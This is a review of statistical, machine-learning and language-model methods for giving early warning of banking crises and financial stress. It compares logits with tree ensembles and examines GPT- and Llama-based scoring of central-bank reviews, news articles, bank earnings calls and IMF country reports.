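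The model is more useful than it looks, because an alarm raises the probability of a crisis from 4% to 14%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. Its relative usefulness at $\mu=0.5$ is 0.6, almost the same as that of Beutel and colleagues' best logit.

Equal weights are a strong assumption. The loss function weighs the share of pre-crisis years missed against the share of calm years falsely flagged, and there are 24 times as many calm years as pre-crisis ones. At $\mu=0.5$, one missed pre-crisis year therefore counts as much as 24 false alarms. That may well be right for a banking crisis, but a supervisor should choose it knowingly, since a governor who has to defend six mistaken warnings for every correct one may want to give false alarms more weight. For half of the alarms to be right at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3%.

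The base rate also affects how accurate a model's alarms appear in published results. In Beutel and colleagues' test, 45 of the logit's 80 alarms were right, or 56%. But the test covered 2005 to 2016, and a fifth of its quarters were pre-crisis. At a base rate of 4%, with the same hit and false alarm rates, only about 18% of the alarms would be right.

### Credit growth and the yield curve

Bluwstein and colleagues compared five kinds of machine-learning model with a logit, mainly by cross-validation. Extremely randomised trees performed best, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.82 for the logit, and only the single decision tree did worse than the logit. With thresholds set to catch 80% of pre-crisis years, the extremely randomised trees gave false alarms in 18% of calm years and the logit in 31%. The sample had 95 pre-crisis rows and 1,154 calm ones, so about 27% of the extremely randomised trees'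 alarms were correct, compared with 18% of the logit's. A supervisor who has to investigate every alarm would therefore have considerably less work with the extremely randomised trees.

The trees gave no warning of six of the 49 crises. Two of these, the British crisis of 1890 and the American one of 1984, involved losses on concentrated lending that did not show up in national totals. Barings had lent too much to Argentina before the first, and lending in Latin America partly caused the second. Another was Japan's crisis of 1997. The model gave high probabilities around 1992, when some historians say that crisis began, but these counted as false alarms. With so few crises, a disagreement between historians about one date can noticeably change a model's score.

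A policymaker also needs to know why the probability is high, which is hard to see from a thousand averaged trees. Bluwstein and colleagues used Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Applied to a model, the method divides the prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed.

An invented model with two inputs predicts an 8% chance of a crisis on average. It predicts 16% if it has only this year's credit growth, 12% if it has only the yield curve, and 30% if it has both. Credit growth adds 8 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after the yield curve, so its Shapley value is the average, 13 points. The yield curve adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9 points. The average prediction and the two Shapley values add up to the model's prediction with both inputs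 (8 + 13 + 9 = 30).

With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $j$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction from that group alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $j$. The trained model needs all twelve inputs, so the program fills in the absent ones with values from the training data and averages the resulting predictions.

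On average, the global yield curve accounted for 23% of the movement in the trees' predictions and global credit growth for 18%. The domestic yield curve and domestic credit growth accounted for 11% each, and no other input for more than 7%. Global credit growth made almost no difference at low and medium levels, but the probability of a crisis climbed steeply once it was well above about 3% a year. A domestic credit boom and a flat global yield curve added more risk together than separately. A plain logit would not capture this interaction or the steep rise in risk at high global credit growth.

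Economists have long used the yield curve to predict recessions, so it might predict crises only because crises and recessions often occur together. Bluwstein and colleagues tested this using the 26 pre-crisis rows whose crises did not follow or coincide with a recession. The domestic slope still predicted these crises, but the global slope no longer clearly did. They offer two explanations for the domestic effect. Banks borrow at short-term rates and lend at long-term rates, so a flat curve reduces their profits. A flat curve may also push investors into riskier assets for higher returns, which would explain why it was a stronger warning sign when interest rates were low.

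A Shapley value shows how a model uses an input, but the model may be wrong about the economy. The debt service ratio, which measures the burden of interest payments, had some influence on the trees' predictions, but its contributions did not reliably match actual crises. The method as used here also treats the inputs as independent, although interest rates and credit are clearly related. The researchers think this assumption matters little, because five different kinds of model gave the same four inputs the most weight.

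### Why the logit won elsewhere

Beutel and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about machine learning. They used ten inputs and quarterly data for 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, which included 22 banking crises. They compared a logit with a single tree, a random forest, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between calm and pre-crisis quarters) and nearest neighbours (which looks up the most similar past quarters). On the training data, the random forest had a relative usefulness of 0.99 and the logit 0.51. In the recursive test, the logit scored 0.60 and the random forest about zero. The forest caught 10 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters.

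They attribute the collapse to overfitting. In their thought experiment, the true probability of a crisis is 80% in half of all cases and 20% in the other half. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly, and gave an alarm whenever they exceeded 50%, would still miss a fifth of the crises and give false alarms in a fifth of the calm cases, for a relative usefulness of 0.6. No model can do better in this setting in the long run, so a score of 0.99 on training data suggests that the forest had fitted random noise as well as the real pattern.

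The two studies look less contradictory when the tests are side by side. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Bluwstein and colleagues, cross-validation | Bluwstein and colleagues, recursive, 1946–2016 | Beutel and colleagues, recursive, 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Single tree | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.87 | 0.81 | – |
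| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |

When Bluwstein and colleagues ran their own recursive test, machine learning performed only slightly better, and none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Much of the advantage in their headline result therefore depends on cross-validation, which can overstate the accuracy of flexible models because information leaks between the training and test groups.

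They tested for these leaks. If every country has the same figure for global credit growth in 2007, a flexible model can use that figure to identify the year and associate it with crises. To demonstrate this, they shuffled the global figures between years, which removed their economic meaning, and trained the trees on one shuffled variable alone. The AUC was still 0.82. They therefore calculate each country's global inputs without that country's own data, so that the figures differ slightly between countries. They also tried a much stricter cross-validation that kept all rows from the same year, and from the same crisis, together. The AUC of the extremely randomised trees fell from 0.87 to 0.77, but the trees still beat the logit by at least 0.04.

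Leaks cannot fully explain why the results differ, because the random forest scored 0.79 in one recursive test and 0.52 in the other. Gaston Gelos, an economist at the BIS, notes that the more positive results come from studies that define crises more broadly. This is only part of the explanation, since Bluwstein and colleagues' definition also concerns banks. But Beutel and colleagues counted only crises with at least partly domestic causes, and their inputs included neither the yield curve nor credit growth abroad. They also had less than half as many crises to learn from, and their test consisted mostly of the crisis of 2007–08. Bluwstein and colleagues also balanced the numbers of calm and pre-crisis rows before training, in two different ways, and reported the better result for each model. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so we cannot tell from them which mattered most.

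The sensible default for a supervisor is to keep a logit and require any more complex model to outperform it in a recursive test. The logit is also easier to explain. In Beutel and colleagues' version, an unusually large rise in credit (one standard deviation) adds about 3.8 percentage points to a crisis probability that averages 9.5%. These results date from 2018 and 2021, and algorithms have improved since, but better algorithms don't increase the number of past crises available to train them.

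### Forecasting market stress instead

Crises are rare, so one approach is to forecast something more common, such as market stress. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built indicators of conditions in the American markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. They argue that existing stress indices often fail to separate general market sentiment from specific vulnerabilities.

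Aldasoro and colleagues use random forests to forecast the whole range of possible outcomes, including how bad conditions could get in the worst few per cent of cases. They measure accuracy with the quantile loss. If $q$ is the forecast for quantile $\tau$ and $y$ is the outcome, the loss is $\tau(y-q)$ when the outcome is above the forecast and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ when it is below. For the 95th percentile of stress, underestimating by one point therefore adds 19 times as much to the loss as overestimating by one point. They report that the forests' loss was up to 27% lower than that of autoregressive models, with the largest gains three to twelve months ahead. An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own past, so part of the gain may come from giving the forests more information rather than from the method itself.

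*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025), by a second BIS team, covers foreign exchange. According to a BIS speech on both papers, the team used recurrent neural networks to forecast when the market would stop working properly. These networks process a series in order and carry information forward from each step to the next. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) at the London School of Economics sees promise in this approach because traditional models give many false alarms and handle feedback poorly. For example, traders who cannot borrow have to sell, and their selling makes it harder for others to borrow. However, markets often recover from such episodes without a wider crisis, so forecasting market stress is a narrower task than forecasting systemic risk.

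### Rare crises and recurring weaknesses

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) doubt that more data or better algorithms will solve the problem. They agree that AI suits the supervision of single firms, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. For the system as a whole, they add several arguments to Danielsson's point that crises are rare and differ from one another.

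Analysts usually learn too late which details of a crisis mattered. Before 2008, the important data concerned subprime mortgages inside complex securities. Banks had kept the parts of these securities that their models handled worst, and nobody had an overview of the market. An analyst who tried to watch every possible weakness of this kind would be overwhelmed by false alarms.

A selection effect also skews the data. Authorities try to prevent the crises they see coming, so those that happen are mostly ones that surprised them. People also change their behaviour in response to supervision. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. If supervisors act on bank credit, for example, lending may move to firms outside their view. The worst losses come from how people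 react to one another in a panic, and data from calm years contain little evidence of those reactions.

Finally, the authorities' aims are unclear in advance and change with politics, so past rescues are a poor guide to the next one.

The reply is that crises with different triggers still share vulnerabilities. Danielsson and Uthemann concede much of this. They trace every crisis to the same three weaknesses, but consider them too abstract to help a machine: too much debt, a rush for safe and liquid assets under stress, and a lack of transparency that makes people distrust each other. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can measure these weaknesses well enough and early enough, and there is some evidence on this.

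Credit growth and the yield curve are rough measures of such weaknesses, and they have remained useful for a long time. When Bluwstein and colleagues trained separate models on the years before and after the Second World War, their main findings held in both. In a harder test, Beutel and colleagues fitted the logit only to data from mid-2005 onwards, which mostly cover one crisis, and used it to "predict" the previous three decades. It caught 65% of pre-crisis quarters but gave false alarms in 38% of calm ones, with an AUC of 0.68. The 2008 crisis therefore resembled earlier ones, but not closely.

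The 2008 crisis is the only one for which global credit growth was by far the most important predictor. Germany and Switzerland had crises then because their banks were exposed to trouble abroad, even though domestic credit was falling relative to GDP. A model without global data would have been unlikely to predict either crisis.

The selection effect is harder to correct, and it will get worse if supervisors use these models. If a model warns of a credit boom, the supervisor raises capital requirements and no crisis follows, the warning will count as a false alarm. Retraining the model on that case will weaken the link it finds between credit booms and crises. Bluwstein and colleagues suspect that some of their own false alarms were crises that policy prevented. Supervisors can at least record when they intervened, so that later modellers can treat those years separately.

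Changing aims complicate the use of a forecast more than the forecast itself. Estimating the probability of a crisis requires a definition of a crisis, but not a decision about whom to rescue. The choice of definition still affects the results. When Beutel and colleagues switched to another well-known list of crisis dates, their results changed more than in any other check, although the logit with all ten inputs still had the highest relative usefulness. The weight $\mu$ depends on aims and cannot be derived from historical data.

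Beutel and colleagues suggest a way to use the forecasts that accounts for their uncertainty. They would recommend action if the estimated probability is clearly above the threshold, no action if it is clearly below, and further investigation by analysts if the difference is not statistically significant. In their recursive test, the recommendation was clear in 139 of 301 quarters, with only five false alarms and six misses. Analysts would have had to investigate the other 162 quarters, including 21 of the 60 that preceded a crisis.

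## How language models read risk in reports and news

When an early-warning model gives an unclear result, analysts follow it up by reading newspapers, company reports and transcripts of bankers' calls with investors. These sources may mention a danger months before it appears in official statistics. They also cover triggers, such as wars and sudden losses of confidence, that are hard to express as numbers. No team can read a million newspaper articles and apply the same standard to each, but language models have made this feasible.

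### From documents to an indicator

To turn text into a risk indicator, researchers first select documents, for example every article in one newspaper since 2005. They split long documents into pieces, often single sentences, because one label for a whole report would hide the mix of good and bad news in it. A classifier or a language model then labels each piece, perhaps as "negative" or as a warning of a crisis. The researchers convert the labels to numbers and average them for each month to get an indicator they can plot over time.

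The choices made at each step can change the measured level of risk. If a newspaper publishes twice as many articles in March as in February, the number of worrying articles may double even if risk has not risen, so researchers usually use shares or averages. Methods differ most at the labelling step.

### One sentence, three readings

The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses risks to the euro area twice a year in its *Financial Stability Review*. In the overview of the May 2026 issue, it wrote that finance and the economy worldwide had been "remarkably resilient going into 2026, despite a series of uncertainty shocks". In *From dictionaries to AI*, Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of labelling such sentences. Applying each method's rules by hand to the ECB's sentence gives three rather different readings.

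The oldest method is to count words from a list of positive and negative terms. Fell and colleagues followed a Federal Reserve list with 96 positive and 295 negative terms. If "resilient" is listed as positive and "uncertainty" and "shocks" as negative, our sentence scores negative by two words to one, although its point is that the shocks did little harm. Fell and colleagues give a simpler example, in which "the contraction is deepening" and "the contraction is easing" get the same score. But anyone can check which words produced a result, and the result is the same on every run.

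FinBERT is a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. Its developers trained it on Reuters financial news and then on about 4,800 sentences that people had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. It gives a probability for each label, and the researchers keep the most likely one. Since FinBERT processes the whole sentence, including "despite", it would probably label our sentence positive. But a positive label means that the sentence sounds like good financial news, not that risk is lower. "Banks earned record profits from lending to property developers" also sounds like good news, but a supervisor might read it as a growing vulnerability.

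A prompted language model follows written instructions. Fell and colleagues instructed a GPT model to decide whether a sentence makes a judgement about financial stability, whether it looks backward or forward, and whether it implies that risk is rising (negative), falling (positive) or neither (neutral). Our sentence might count as a judgement, because resilience is a judgement about how well the system copes, but a strict reader could call the sentence a description. It looks backward, and if it counts as a judgement, its label would be positive or perhaps neutral.

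Researchers can change what a prompted model measures by rewriting its prompt, but changing a trained classifier takes more work. In *ECB perception of non-banks*, Dalloul and Tiza Mimun (2026) found no existing tool that accurately tracked how ECB speeches portray investment funds, insurers and other non-bank firms, so they labelled 1,300 sentences by hand and trained a model on them.

All three methods score our sentence on its own. The previous sentence in the review is about the outbreak of war in the Middle East, so a person reading the passage would take the resilience as background to bad news.

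### Two decades of the Financial Stability Review

Fell and colleagues, who work at the ECB, applied the three methods to all 43 issues of the review from 2004 to 2025. They tried several GPT models and kept one that agreed well with human labels at a reasonable cost, but do not name it. For each issue, they calculated a net score between −1 and 1, where a higher number means more worry:

$$\text{net score}=\frac{\text{negative}-\text{positive}}{\text{negative}+\text{neutral}+\text{positive}}$$

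The scores rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.84 between the word list and FinBERT, 0.82 between the word list and GPT, and 0.73 between FinBERT and GPT. A free list of 391 words therefore tracks the broad cycle in the ECB's tone nearly as well as a language model.

The levels of the scores differed more. GPT's scores were generally more negative, with sharper peaks in crises, and they showed more risk before the 2008 crisis. The main reason is that the researchers counted only the sentences that GPT had classed as judgements about risk, about half of the total. Suppose an issue has 1,000 sentences, and GPT classes 500 as judgements about risk, of which 250 are negative, 150 neutral and 100 positive. The net negative score is (250 − 100)/500, or 0.30. Counting the other 500 sentences, which only describe events, as neutral would halve the score to 0.15. FinBERT's scores stayed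 closest to neutral, probably because central bankers write more drily than the journalists whose articles it was trained on.

In a crisis, the scores for all chapters worsen together, whether the subject is banks, markets or the wider economy. Afterwards they diverge, so a better average can hide a sector still in trouble. Fell and colleagues also find that negative sentiment rises before stress peaks and then falls, partly because the review shifts its coverage to the measures that are stabilising the system.

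That rise is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The researchers date each episode by the peak of a market stress index, when a crisis is usually well under way. They also fill in the quarters between two issues by drawing a straight line between their scores. If the spring issue scores 0.1 and the autumn issue 0.5, the summer gets 0.3, even if nobody at the ECB became more worried until September.

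A more basic limit is that the review contains what the ECB already thinks, so scoring it cannot alert the ECB to a danger that its own staff have missed. Scoring can help with drafting, and Fell and colleagues suggest comparing the tone of successive drafts with the risk rankings that staff have agreed. If a chapter has become much calmer but the analysis behind it has not changed, an editor should ask why.

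### Scoring the news for triggers

A central bank needs other people's text to find dangers it has not yet written about. *A SPOT in the dark*, a working paper by Kellner, Lang and colleagues that the ECB published in July 2026, uses the *Financial Times*. Its indicator is called SPOT, short for the severity and probability of triggers. Economists already have decent measures of vulnerabilities such as high debt, but assess triggers mostly by informal judgement.

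Kellner and colleagues gave about 1.07 million articles, from January 2005 to May 2026, to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used three prompts:

1. Is the article mainly about economics or finance? This left 654,000 articles.
2. Does it signal an event that could do severe harm to the euro area's economy or financial system within the next year? Severe harm includes a shrinking economy, losses across the banking system and large withdrawals of deposits. About 146,000 articles passed.
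3. How probable is the event, how severe would it be, when would it strike and what kind of event is it? The model rates probability and severity from 0 to 3.

SPOT multiplies the two ratings and averages the result over all $N_t$ economic articles in month $t$:

$$\text{SPOT}_t=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}P_i\times S_i$$

An April 2025 article about American shares losing $2.5 trillion in value after Donald Trump announced new tariffs got 3 for probability and 3 for severity, which multiply to give a score of 9. A 2021 article about strong growth in eurozone business failed at the second prompt and scored 0. SPOT is the average score, so if ten articles appear in a month and eight score 0, one scores 4 and one scores 9, SPOT is 1.3. Its quarterly average has ranged from 0.39 to 2.22.

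The probability and severity ratings are only ranks, so their product is not an expected loss. The prompt does not define a "likely" event as three times as probable as an "unlikely" one. This has limited effect in practice, because the model rates most flagged articles 2 for both probability and severity. The average product for flagged articles has stayed between 3.9 and 5.7, while the share of articles flagged has varied from 10% to 39%. Most of SPOT's movement therefore comes from the yes-or-no answer to the second prompt.

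### Which events SPOT signalled, and how early

SPOT peaked around the start of the global financial crisis in 2008, the euro area debt crisis in 2011, the pandemic in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It rose again in 2026 with the war in the Middle East. Its breakdown by type of event is sensible, with financial events dominating in 2008 and 2011 and geopolitical ones in 2022 and 2026. The breakdown is an advantage over indices built from market prices, which show that investors are nervous but not why.

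Kellner and colleagues describe SPOT as rising ahead of these events, but the lead seems to be short. In quarterly data, SPOT correlates most closely with the ECB's index of market stress in the same quarter, not a later one. About 90% of the articles with top ratings for probability or severity concern harm within three months or harm that has already begun. The weekly share of flagged articles rose sooner than the monthly share at the start of three of the crises, but it is also more volatile. A few weeks' notice gives a supervisor time to call banks and check their cash, but not to make them build up capital.

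The paper gives no false alarm rate and sets no level of SPOT that would count as an alarm. The evidence suggests that false alarms are common for single articles. Even in the calmest quarter, the model flagged a tenth of economic articles as signalling severe harm within a year, and the euro area economy has grown in most years since 2005.

The tariffs of April 2025 are the closest case to a documented false alarm for the index as a whole. SPOT's measure of harm more than three months ahead peaked after the announcement, but a year later the ECB described the world economy as resilient. The share of articles with top ratings for both probability and severity barely reacted, so a supervisor watching that stricter series would have been less alarmed. Whether this was an error is debatable, because the tariffs were real and a trigger may do little damage if it does not meet a serious vulnerability.

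Kellner and colleagues did run a formal test, though of a different kind. They estimated how badly euro area economies might do in the worst tenth of cases, using current growth and a measure of financial vulnerability. Adding SPOT reduced the quantile loss, the measure described in the previous section, by more than 6% one quarter ahead and more than 10% one year ahead. These reductions were larger than those from standard indices of market stress, geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty. Letting SPOT have a larger effect when vulnerabilities were high improved the reduction by about two more percentage points, as one would expect if triggers and vulnerabilities interact. However, the researchers measured these gains on the same data they used to estimate the models, so the results do not show how well the models forecast new data.

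### What analysts ask bankers

Listed banks hold earnings calls, in which managers present results and answer questions from analysts and investors. In *Utilising Generative AI Tools to Monitor Systemic Risks in Global Banking* (2025), researchers at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, analysed over 11,600 transcripts of calls that 520 banks held between 2019 and 2024. They used Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024.

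The researchers cut each transcript into sections of up to about 2,000 words or pieces of words and kept each question together with its answer. They told the model to list at most seven negative factors in each section, or to answer "Nil". For example, the Bank of Queensland gave an upbeat account of its digital transformation and growth in October 2022, but the model extracted seven negative factors from one passage, including high inflation and rising funding costs.

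To count topics, a smaller model converts each extracted sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. The researchers wrote one typical sentence for each of 37 risks, such as falling currencies or bad loans. They compared its vector $b$ with the vector $a$ of each extracted sentence:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

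A sentence belongs to a topic if its similarity to that topic is above 0.6, and it can belong to up to three topics. About a quarter of sentences fit none, and another algorithm sorts these into groups to look for new risks. In early 2020 it found groups about the pandemic and about suspended dividends, but one of the five main groups consisted of the legal disclaimers that companies attach to their forecasts.

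The researchers' strongest evidence for early warning comes from US loans on offices, shops and other commercial property. Mentions of this risk rose in the second half of 2022, before the share of these loans in arrears rose. Most of the increase came from the question-and-answer sessions, so outsiders were raising the subject more than managers. Banks where the risk was mentioned more often also had more of these loans.

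The HKMA researchers call such signals reliable, but one episode is weak evidence for that. Arrears rise late, because borrowers can keep paying for months after their buildings lose value, and it was widely known that interest rates had been rising since March 2022. The researchers add that banks with more mentions had larger falls in their share prices over "the following one-year horizon". But that year began in June 2022, before the calls, so part of the fall may have prompted the questions. The researchers also do not report how often mentions of a risk rose and no trouble followed.

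### What moves an indicator besides risk

SPOT depends on what the *Financial Times* chooses to cover. Thirty articles about one tariff announcement count thirty times, while a slow decline in lending standards may get a single article or none. The first prompt also excludes articles about a single firm unless they describe effects on the wider economy or financial system. It would therefore exclude an early article about one bank's losses on long-term bonds, like those that brought down Silicon Valley Bank, unless the journalist had already described the wider danger.

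The number of articles in the archive also varies, from 1,610 to 6,705 a month, according to an earlier draft that Kellner and colleagues presented in June 2026. Averaging corrects for this but not for changes in the mix of articles. The HKMA's figures have a similar weakness, because the researchers divide by the number of transcripts and not by their length. Longer calls can raise the figures because they have more sections, and the model can list seven negative factors in each.

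News can also repeat a supervisor's own warnings. In November 2026, Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported the ECB's view that a change in the story about AI could set off a sudden fall in markets. If the *Financial Times* runs a similar article, GPT-4o-mini may well flag it as a possible trigger. SPOT would then rise because of the ECB's own warning, and staff could mistake the increase for independent confirmation.

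The wording of a prompt matters as well. The first SPOT prompt tells the model "When in doubt, output 0", but the second has no such line, and adding one would probably reduce the share of articles flagged. In the June draft, Kellner and colleagues tried two prompts on three models, with a sample of 100 articles per month. On average, the resulting versions of SPOT differed from the middle one by between 6% and 15%. The July paper leaves this test out and varies only the model:

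| Model | Share of articles flagged | Correlation with the GPT-4o-mini index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 0.85 |

The correlations show that the models broadly match on when risk was high, but they differ in how much evidence they require for a warning. GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly everything that GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o rejected about two-thirds of what GPT-4o-mini flagged. If GPT-4o is more accurate, most of the warnings behind the published index are false positives. Kellner and colleagues compare the models with each other and not with human readers, so it is unclear which threshold is right.

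For a supervisor, the practical danger is a change of model halfway through a series. If the ECB had moved from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o one January, the share of flagged articles would have fallen by about two-thirds that month, and a careless reader might have seen an outbreak of calm. The remedy is to run the new model over the whole archive, which means labelling some 650,000 articles again, and to publish both series for a while. An institution that keeps its own copy of an open model, as the HKMA can with Llama, can at least choose when to switch. (A newer model may also remember how past crises turned out, a problem for the next section.)

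Finally, the HKMA researchers worry that bank managers will choose words that earn better marks from AI tools, though their study does not measure whether this has happened. It would be another case of Goodhart's law. Managers can easily avoid a list of 295 negative words, for example by replacing "losses" with "results below plan". Getting a better mark from a language model takes more effort, but a bank can test its draft speech on a similar model and revise it until the model lists fewer negative factors.

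Managers have less control over analysts' questions than over their own presentation, and the commercial property risk came up mainly in the question sessions. A supervisor could therefore track the two separately, and look more closely at a bank when its presentation becomes more positive but the tone of the questions and the loan data don't improve.

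## How humans and machines compare on the same task

Kellner and colleagues had no human readings of their news articles to compare with the models' warnings. Human readings are available for some reports by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In most years, IMF staff discuss economic policy with each member country and write an "Article IV" report. IMF economists have used a questionnaire to grade how well these reports cover the links between finance and the wider economy. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, gave language models the same questionnaire.

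### Grading the IMF's country reports

The comparison covered 543 reports from 2016 to 2024, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. The models read one report at a time and rated it from 1 to 4, in steps of 0.1, on its analysis of finance and the economy, its assessment of systemic risk, and how well its policy advice followed from the risks. They also answered 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report covered climate-related risks to the financial sector. The economists' answers to these questions go back only to 2022. The ratings measure how good the report is, not how safe the country is, so a report on a country close to a banking crisis deserves the top rating of 4 if it explains the danger well.

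All the models came from OpenAI: GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (late 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). These results are for the 2024 reports.

| | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" on ratings | 59% | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| Overall rating within half a point of the economists' | 44% | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Same answer to yes-or-no questions | 75% | 81% | 76% | 81% |
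| Model's average stated confidence | – | 81% | 86% | 88% |

"Accuracy" is defined loosely here. A rating counts as correct if the model's rating and the economists' rating are on the same side of 3, so 3.0 and 4.0 agree but 2.9 and 3.0 do not. The overall ratings matched exactly in at most 5% of cases. The later models also had a better prompt, with examples of what economists had written about strong and weak reports, so we can't credit the whole improvement over GPT-4o to the models.

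Accuracy was much lower for older reports, and GPT-5 scored only 34% for 2019. The published rates imply that it rated most of that year's weak reports too highly. The economists gave 12 of the 64 reports a 3 or more, while GPT-5 gave 54 of them a 3 or more, including all 12. It therefore agreed with the economists on those 12 and on only 10 of the 52 they rated below 3. Rating every report below 3 would have scored 81%.

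By 2024 the economists gave about 72 of 133 reports a 3 or more, and GPT-5 gave about 105. Even if GPT-5 had recognised weak reports no better than it did for 2019, the change in the economists' grades would have raised its accuracy from 34% to about 63%. Only the last nine points came from recognising more of the weak reports, about 26 of 61. GPT-5 passed more than half of the weak reports, which are the ones a reviewer mainly wants to find.

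Ganum and Atashbar call this tendency optimism and suggest several causes. Developers train models to be helpful, which may discourage harsh verdicts. A model may also give a report credit for including a section on systemic risk without judging the section's quality. Finally, economists may rate each report relative to others, while the model rates each one separately. Asking a model to rank a batch of reports would test the last explanation.

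The models' ratings were also less spread out. The economists rated reports on low-income countries 0.77 points below those on advanced economies, while the gap was about 0.4 points for GPT-5 and o1. (For GPT-4.1 it was 0.85, so this isn't true of every model.)

On the yes-or-no questions, the models agreed with the economists most often on plain facts. Across the four models, the estimated chance of a match was 97% for general information about the report but 62% for questions about structural vulnerabilities. It was 80% for factual questions and 71% for open-ended ones. One question asked whether a report covered any financial policies beyond a given list. The models often answered yes because the report mentioned fintech or deposit insurance, but the economists required a substantive discussion.

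The models' stated confidence was of limited help in finding their errors. GPT-4.1 was 86% confident on average but matched the economists 76% of the time. o1's average confidence was about right, but the models were only slightly less confident on open-ended questions, where they did worse. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss many disagreements.

GPT-4.1 was fairly consistent across repeated runs. When it assessed a sample of 35 reports a second time, it gave the same yes-or-no answer in 93% of cases and a rating on the same side of 3 in 83%. Its ratings differed between runs 17% of the time and from the economists' ratings 29% of the time. Some of that 29% must be noise, which averaging several runs would reduce.

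Changing a model's settings may not remove the noise in its answers. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) set the "temperature" of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to zero, which should make the model pick its most probable answer. Its estimates of past GDP growth still varied almost as much as before.

### Agreement is not accuracy

All these percentages measure agreement with the IMF's economists. If the economists are wrong about a report, a model that makes the same mistake is marked correct. The economists may also know things about a country that aren't in the report, as Ganum and Atashbar point out, so a model can read the report correctly and still be marked wrong.

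How impressive 75% agreement is depends on how good the economists are. Suppose they are right about a report with probability $p$, the model is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

If the economists are right 85% of the time, 75% agreement implies that the model is right about 86% of the time, or about as often as they are. If they are right 95% of the time, it implies that the model is right only 78% of the time. Ganum and Atashbar do not report how often two economists agree, which would help to show which case is more likely. Experts can disagree a good deal, as American bank examiners do. If the economists and the model tend to make the same mistakes, agreement makes the model look better than it is.

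Company earnings provide a cleaner test because the true figure is published a few months later. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 fairly small open models could forecast companies' next quarterly earnings per share from their regulatory filings. When the models produced their own forecasts, 41% fell within the range of professional analysts' forecasts. Asking the models to adjust the analysts' average instead raised that share to 60% but made the forecasts less accurate, so an evaluator who measured only resemblance to experts would have chosen the worse method.

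A model that disagrees with experts is not necessarily wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), a cybersecurity study, compared five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with human experts on 18 questions. The models gave an average risk rating of 1.94, against 3.60 for the experts. This resembles the IMF result, but without a record of actual losses, nobody can tell whether the models rated the risks too low or the experts rated them too high.

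### An AI analyst for shares

Forecasts can also be checked against actual share prices. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" that predicts a company's share price a year ahead. They compared it with human forecasts from a database of 948,054 price targets set by 11,341 analysts for 6,190 firms. The AI analyst combined several machine-learning methods, including random forests and neural networks, but was not a language model. It used company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of firms' disclosures. The researchers deliberately left the analysts' own forecasts out of its inputs.

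The AI analyst beat human analysts in 54.5% of comparisons from 2001 to 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), which gives the figures from the published version. Part of this narrow lead came from predictable biases in the human analysts' forecasts, which can arise from incentives or psychology. When the researchers used machine learning to remove these biases, the human analysts' share of wins rose from 45.5% to 46.5%.

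That correction closes about 22% of the gap between 45.5% and an even 50%. In the 2022 draft, the same calculation gave 69%. The published figures suggest that most of the machine's lead came from handling information better, but this estimate is not very firm because it changed so much between versions.

The analysts did relatively well on small firms with thinly traded shares, firms whose value lies in research or know-how, firms in fast-changing industries, and firms at risk of financial distress. The machine did best where there was a lot of public information to process. Supervisors care most about firms in distress, so the analysts' results on those firms are encouraging for human judgement, although forecasting a share price is different from forecasting a default.

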